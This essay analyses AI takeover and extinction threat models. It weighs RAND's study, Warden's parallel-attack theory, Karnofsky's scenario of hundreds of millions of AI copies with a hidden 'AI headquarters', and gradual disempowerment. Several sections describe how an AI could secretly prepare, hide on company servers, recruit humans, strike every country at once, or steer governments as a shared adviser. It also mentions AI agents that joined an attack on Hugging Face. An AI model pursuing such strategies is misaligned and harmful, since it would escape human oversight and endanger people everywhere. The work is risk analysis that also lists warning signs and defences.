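Vermeer has remained skeptical of forecasts. L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes him as calling predictions of extinction "prophecies", because they depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. The columnist goes further, saying that AI is not about to extinguish humankind and that people should worry about the humans who fail to supervise it. This is more reassuring than the study justifies, since Vermeer concluded in 2025 that it was "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone, though it would be immensely difficult.

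### The Observatory's reply

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI could gain control while killing far fewer people than RAND's study assumed. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory they want to rule, and the Observatory gave the example of the Dutch, who surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

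A community that hides from a pandemic may only have to hold out until the disease has passed, but an AI that already ruled the rest of the world could spend centuries looking for a hidden community. In the discussion below the reply, a defender of the Observatory's position adds that genocides have often needed little technology, because whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another.

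The Observatory also sees no reason an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND examined. RAND's team was trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than itself, so its failure to find a way to kill everyone doesn't prove none exists. An AI might not need generally capable robots, because it could hire people with stolen money. It might also manipulate people's beliefs so thoroughly that they never resist.

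One commenter said that the reply needed a concrete example. Another accepted that nobody can reason like a superhuman AI but pointed out that even such an AI would have a limited set of tools. They thought the Observatory should have started by naming a strategy that RAND had missed. They also accused the Observatory of changing the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction.

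The commenters are right that an AI might well think of a method that three researchers didn't, but we can't infer from this how likely extinction is, and no study could rule it out. The argument about control is stronger because it doesn't depend on a new weapon, but it needs an account of how an AI would get control of a world with many governments. The Observatory offers little beyond Rotterdam and some general remarks about hacking and persuasion.

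The Observatory also found the full report more worrying than Vermeer's summary. By its reading, the report treats two of the three ways AI might lead to nuclear war as serious risks, and classes them as non-existential only because a single nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone. A war could therefore kill billions of people without contradicting RAND's starting hypothesis.

The dispute returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who works there, put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10 percent. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks literal extinction is the most likely outcome. It also quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objects that a scientific claim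 must be possible to prove or disprove.

People in this debate often estimate different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. It reports Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, which is not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure for the death of all humans. People living in so many places is a good reason to lower Hubinger's figure, but it matters much less for an estimate that includes losing control.

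### What dispersion protects against

Dispersion helps most against dangers that weaken with distance or that people can avoid by isolating themselves. It also gives people who haven't yet been hit time to find out what is happening. It doesn't help against dangers that reach everyone, which require other protections.

| Shared weakness | Does living far apart help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
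| Vulnerability to nuclear attack | Yes, though not against the effects on climate | Fewer warheads |
| Vulnerability to infection | Yes, if communities isolate themselves in time | Better pandemic surveillance |
| Dependence on one atmosphere | No | Limits on the most powerful warming gases |
| Use of the same software | No | A mix of products and gradual updates |
| Reliance on the same AI models | No | Independently developed models and people who can work without them |

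Vermeer recommends the first three remedies whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. He opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits.

Variety in software makes it less likely that an attacker can get into every country, but more likely that it can get into at least one. Variety makes them more like Machiavelli's France, easy to enter but hard to hold. Suppose ten countries each have a 10 percent chance of using a product with a serious hidden flaw. If they all use the same product, there is a 10 percent chance that an attacker can get into all of them, and otherwise it can't get into any. If each uses a different product and the flaws are independent, the chance that it can get into at least one rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, while the chance that it can get into all ten falls to one in ten billion.

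The protection is also weaker if the ten products are less independent than they look. Their makers may build on the same free software or train their AIs on much of the same data. Governments that believed they had ten independent systems could discover during an attack that they had only one or two.

Dispersion offers even less protection against a slow loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that permanent disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, because people could hand more and more decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. Benjamin Boudreaux, who has modeled this process with Moon, warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there might be no clear moment when people lose their agency. The distance between countries would not protect them if they all made similar choices for similar reasons.

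Even in a sudden catastrophe, dispersion protects the species better than it protects human control. The 800,000 survivors in Vermeer's illustration would average about 4,000 per country, many of them alone or in small groups, with hardly any working industry. They might be enough to repopulate the world, but they would have little chance of taking it back from an AI that still had working factories and robots.

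## Takeover without a center of gravity

An AI might take over even if humanity has no center of gravity and no shared fatal weakness. If it were strong enough, it could attack every major country separately at the same time. Or it might never have to attack, because people could hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they lost control of their own institutions.

### Warden's five rings

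John Warden, a US Air Force colonel, made the best-known argument for striking many targets at once. In *The Enemy as a System* (1995), he describes any opponent as five rings with the leadership in the middle, and compares the rings to the parts of a body. The last column of this table extends his rings to humanity.

| Ring | In a body | In a state | For humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Brain | Government, with its communications and security | Nearly two hundred governments |
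| Organic essentials | Food, oxygen and the vital organs | Energy, food and money | Many separate power grids and food supplies |
| Infrastructure | Blood vessels, bones and muscles | Roads, airfields and factories | Mostly national, with some shared networks |
| Population | Cells | People | More than eight billion people |
| Fighting mechanism | White blood cells | Armed forces, police and firefighters | Many armed forces, no common one |

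Warden treats every ring as a center of gravity. Echevarria objects that this produces so many centers that the concept becomes absurd. He is right about the term, but the objection doesn't affect Warden's plan, because an attacker who can hit everything doesn't need to know which part holds the enemy together.

The plan depends on speed. Warden estimates that a state has a few hundred vital targets, most of them expensive and hard to repair, with few backups. Suppose it has 300 and can repair two a day. An attacker who hits two a day never gets ahead of the repairs. If the attacker hits all 300 in one night, repairs will take 150 days, and longer if the crews have no fuel or electricity. Warden calls the fast method parallel attack and the slow one serial attack. "With parallel warfare, it all goes down at once," says an Air Staff officer in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Deep Strike*, describing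 the hoped-for result.

Warden wants the damage to persuade the enemy's leaders to give in. If they refuse, he wants it to leave them physically unable to resist, a condition he calls strategic paralysis. In Schelling's terms, a parallel attack is coercion first, and brute force if coercion fails.

At 300 vital targets per country, an AI attacking all 193 members of the United Nations would face about 58,000 targets. Warden counts roughly ten separate points to hit on each target, which makes about 580,000 points. Small countries would have far fewer targets, and an AI could ignore many of them, but the nine nuclear-armed states alone would have 2,700 targets and 27,000 points.

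Warden also concedes that his model works less well when a whole people rises up against an invader. He says this can happen when the invader is so terrible that people see no hope in surrender, and then "each person becomes a strategic entity unto himself". He treats this as a special case, but it would be the normal case for an AI that wanted everyone dead, at least once people understood what it wanted.

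### The air campaign against Iraq

Warden's staff led the planning of the air campaign against Iraq in 1991. *Warden Vs Pape* (Bence, 2000) describes the campaign's four phases. Aircraft would attack strategic targets in Iraq, then air defenses in Kuwait, then the Iraqi army there, and finally support a ground offensive. Warden hoped that the first phase would make the ground offensive unnecessary. Schwarzkopf, the commander in chief, ran the first three phases at the same time and gradually directed more of the bombing at the army.

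The opening of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq came closer to a parallel attack than anything before it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the coalition attacked 152 targets on the first night, as well as army units, and flew more than 1,300 offensive sorties in the first 24 hours. The plan for that day listed more targets than the US Eighth Air Force hit in all of 1942 and 1943.

Bence thinks the bombing paralyzed Iraq's leaders, but he accepts that their troops in Kuwait showed no sign of leaving. The coalition bombed for 43 days in all and needed a ground offensive to drive the troops out. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. In 1993, the Los Angeles Times' *Air Power* reported that an official study of the air war gave air power much of the credit for the victory but also recorded failures that the military had played down. The attackers had almost unchallenged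 control of the sky, so Iraq was a fairly easy test.

#### Pape's evidence

The political scientist Robert Pape has been Warden's main critic. He distinguishes four ways to coerce an enemy from the air. Punishment hurts civilians so that they turn on their government. A risk strategy gradually raises the damage to civilians so that the government gives in to avoid worse. Decapitation attacks leaders and their communications, and denial destroys the armed forces the enemy needs to get what it wants. Pape thinks denial works best.

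In a 1997 assessment quoted in brucemillerca's *Decapitation strikes*, Pape wrote that Warden's attempt to decapitate Iraq "failed completely". He thought air power did help force Iraq out of Kuwait, by weakening the army's defense against the coming ground attack. In *The True Worth of Air Power* (2004), Pape adds that precise weapons have made it easier to destroy an army from the air, but only while ground forces hold it in place. Troops can scatter and hide from aircraft unless they also have to stay together to fight tanks.

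Pape's newsletter article *The Air Power Illusion* gives one reason bombing rarely turns a state against its rulers. People under foreign attack direct their fear at the attacker, and the security services gain authority. The July 1944 plot by German officers to kill Hitler failed partly because other leaders feared occupation more than they disliked him.

War on the Rocks summarizes several replies to Pape. Warden objected that many conflicts concern more than territory, so destroying the army that holds a territory can't resolve them all. The analyst Barry Watts thought Pape allowed too little for chance and uncertainty. Bence argues that attacks on leaders and on armies work best together. His example is Bosnia in 1995, where NATO aircraft began striking 56 targets at the end of August and the Serb leadership accepted the UN's demands about two weeks later. But Croatian and Bosnian government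 troops were taking ground from the Serbs during those weeks, so the case fits Pape's theory at least as well.

The 2026 war against Iran tested the idea again with better weapons. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* lists air defenses, command centers, missile and drone sites, naval forces and communications among the targets. The first raid killed the supreme leader but "neither toppled the regime nor produced an immediate wave of popular opposition", according to Brookings' *After the strike*. Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) says six weeks of intensive bombing led to a deal that was a draw at best. Early in the war, Pape told CBS News that states had tried to topple regimes with air power alone for over a century and that "it has never worked".

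This is a strong record against coercion from the air, but weaker evidence about an AI. The states in Pape's cases bombed to make the enemy's government do something, and in 1991 and 2026 they tried to limit civilian deaths. An AI willing to let whole cities starve could hit targets those states avoided. It would still need robots or human allies on the ground afterwards, because bombing can't occupy territory.

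### An attacker with hundreds of millions of copies

Warden's planners could handle one country because they had a large staff and months to prepare. They could not have planned for every country at once, but an AI that can copy itself might.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes this argument in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asks only whether AIs could win if they worked together to overthrow humanity, and he assumes that each AI is no more capable than a skilled person working remotely from a computer.

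How many copies of an AI its developer can run depends on the ratio between the computation used to train it and the computation needed to run it. If training takes as much computation as running one copy for 300 million years, the same machines can afterwards run 300 million copies for one year. Using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimates that the first developer of human-level AI could run several hundred million copies. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines and find ways to run more copies on each one.

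The estimate may be too high, because AI systems now often use a lot of computing power on each task. But even if each copy needed 100 times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, there would still be a few million copies.

With 300 million copies, an AI could assign about 1.5 million to each member of the United Nations. Those copies could study the country's institutions in its own language, work out who would succeed whom, and prepare for many responses. Cortés and Pizarro knew very little about the places they invaded, and in 2026 the United States and Israel misjudged how much of Iran depended on one man. An AI with this many analysts should make fewer such mistakes, and it wouldn't have to take on countries one at a time, the way Qin did.

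Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to the hope that many companies and governments with their own AIs would balance each other. He says that if the AIs are willing to work together against people, it doesn't matter who owns them, only how their total strength compares with that of humans. The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 make such cooperation look less far-fetched, though they all came from one developer.

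### What would still limit it

#### Physical means

Copies of an AI are good at planning, but they can't do physical work by themselves. Karnofsky thinks they could recruit people with money, threats or promises, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. He accepts that if everyone realized what they were doing, people could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. The AIs would therefore first need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property under their control where they could safely run servers and factories. A human ally might be its legal owner. The AIs could also hide on a company's own servers while appearing to work for it.

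A headquarters would let the AIs survive, but they would still need an army. Factories take months or years to build and need materials, power and workers. The AIs could prepare much faster if people had already given AIs control of many robots and weapons, which Karnofsky expects people to do because it is profitable.

#### Secrecy

An AI that planned to strike everywhere would have to prepare in many places, and discovery in any of them could expose the plan. If it ran a separate operation in each of the 193 UN members, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of discovery, the chance that all of them stayed secret would be 0.99^193, or about 14 percent. An attack on one center of gravity would need far fewer preparations. But investigators who discovered one operation might not understand what it was for. If they found a stolen server, they might blame an ordinary criminal gang. Karnofsky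 imagines scattered incidents in which AIs cause trouble and nobody stops using them.

#### Errors

A large attack can mostly succeed and still leave many targets intact. An attacker that destroyed 95 percent of 2,700 vital targets in the nuclear-armed states would miss 135. It could practice parts of the attack in simulation but couldn't rehearse the whole attack in the real world.

Identical copies also tend to make identical mistakes. If one copy misjudges how soldiers will react when their orders stop arriving, the copies assigned to other countries may misjudge it too, and the AI's attack could fail in several countries for the same reason. In a human army, some officer might notice the error.

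#### The defenders' responses

Warden's method works by giving the defender no time to respond, but some responses take little time. Governments could order data centers to disconnect, and submarine crews already have instructions for the loss of their government. People elsewhere could disconnect any AI they suspected, including ones that had no part in the attack. Such responses might cause terrible damage without defeating the attacking AI, but if it expected them, it would have good reason to wait until it could survive them.

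For this route to work, an AI would need computing power and electricity that its enemies couldn't cut off, forces or allies that could hold ground afterwards, and enough secrecy to acquire them. It would also have to strike accurately enough that the surviving states couldn't recover together. Unexplained use of computing power, untraceable money, or agents caught communicating without permission could give warning months or years ahead, but there might be almost no warning once the attack began. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people can start fighting very quickly when they see a chance to win.

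### Losing control without a blow

In Karnofsky's scenario, people put AIs in charge of much of the economy and the AIs then attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control without such an attack, even if no AI ever planned to take control and AI never made a sudden leap in ability.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The systems also need human labor and thought to function, so they can't neglect people for long without damaging themselves. In their view, this dependence explains much of why the systems serve people, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

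In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, people lose that income, and companies have less reason to make what those people want.

Nobody has to choose this outcome. A firm that has a person check every decision will be slower than one that lets an AI decide, and may lose its customers. AI workers can be copied in minutes, need no sleep, and are covered by few of the rules that protect human employees. Even before AI can do a job, firms may stop training people for it and students may stop learning it, which makes replacing human workers with AI more necessary later.

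Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be as rich as before but have less influence. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while labor's share falls from 60 percent to 6 percent. Workers still earn 60, but their income directs a tenth as large a share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

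People might try to protect themselves through politics, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of that money on influencing laws and public opinion. A government that depends on taxes from AI profits would also have less reason to care what its citizens think, and AI could give it more power over what they believe. The central concern in the paper is that these systems, which now help to correct one another, could all weaken together.

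The result could be as permanent as a conquest, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly end in extinction, since people need a lot of resources to live. But it isn't a war in Clausewitz's sense, because nobody compels an enemy to do anything. It also fits the term "takeover" only loosely, because although AIs would end up in control against most people's wishes, people would have agreed to many of the steps.

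### Would people let it happen?

When the paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could make each AI follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost. On that view, owners and voters could ask their AIs to warn them when they were losing influence and to help them keep it. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AIs isn't enough, because competition would still reward whoever gave up the most control. Greenblatt's objection seems strong for people who own or control capable AIs, but it is weaker for someone with no savings whose labor nobody needs, because good advice doesn't provide bargaining power.

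Karnofsky's essay raises another objection, though not in response to this paper. He believes civilization is robust because, over the last century or so, it has come through world wars and drastic changes in technology and values without seeming to come close to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues have a good reply. Past systems depended on people, however badly they treated them, and those that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. That limit might disappear along with the need for human labor.

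Oil-rich states offer a partial test, since they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens' work. Several Gulf monarchies do so and give their citizens little say in government. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has stayed one. This suggests that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, so we can't tell from Norway what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens at all.

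I find the paper more convincing about the direction of the pressure than about whether it is irreversible. As long as people staff the army and the police, an elected government can tax AI companies, restrict them or take them over. A loss of control becomes much harder to reverse once a government can enforce its orders with machines.

For this route to work, AI would have to replace people in nearly all kinds of work, including physical work and the use of force, and voters would have to fail to protect their position while they still could. There would be years of warning, much of it public. Labor's share of income would fall, governments would rely less on taxes from wages, and officials would approve more decisions that they hadn't examined. But the economy might be booming at the same time, and no single event would be as obvious as an attack.

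### How a center could appear

These changes could also give humanity a center of gravity it doesn't have now. Governments that let AI do more of their work will probably buy it from the few companies that can afford to develop the best models. Ministries, armies and banks that have never dealt with each other might then depend on the same model for their decisions.

If many governments relied on the same AI model and it failed, they would suffer a common-cause failure, like the companies whose computers crashed after CrowdStrike's update. A model that deliberately steered them all would be closer to a center of gravity in Clausewitz's sense. He placed the allies' center with Blücher in 1814 because Blücher pulled the others in his direction, and a trusted AI adviser could do the same to many governments. It wouldn't need to strike the center, because it would already occupy it. It could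 give each government slightly different advice or threaten to stop working.

The danger of relying on a shared AI model depends less on how many organizations use it than on how long they would need to replace it. The US Defense Department has tried to avoid relying on one supplier. In July 2025 it gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them but gave the department six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the order in court, so the deadline shows only how long officials expected a switch to take. Even six months, which is quick for a government, would be much too slow in a war that might last days.

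Switching is also easier for one customer than for all customers at once. Imagine three AI companies that each serve a third of the world's demand and have a quarter more capacity than they use. If one company's models became unusable, the other two could cover about 83 percent of total demand. If two failed, the third could cover about 42 percent. Governments would have to decide who went without. Switching wouldn't help if the surviving models had the same flaw.

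An organization could instead go back to doing the work without AI, and for now most could probably manage it. The Cloudflare failure that cut many people off from ChatGPT for several hours in November 2025 was mainly an inconvenience. But if firms and students stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, as Kulveit and colleagues predict, organizations could start to lose this fallback before AI has fully taken over the work. An office that switched off its AI for a day each year would at least find out whether its staff could still do the work themselves.
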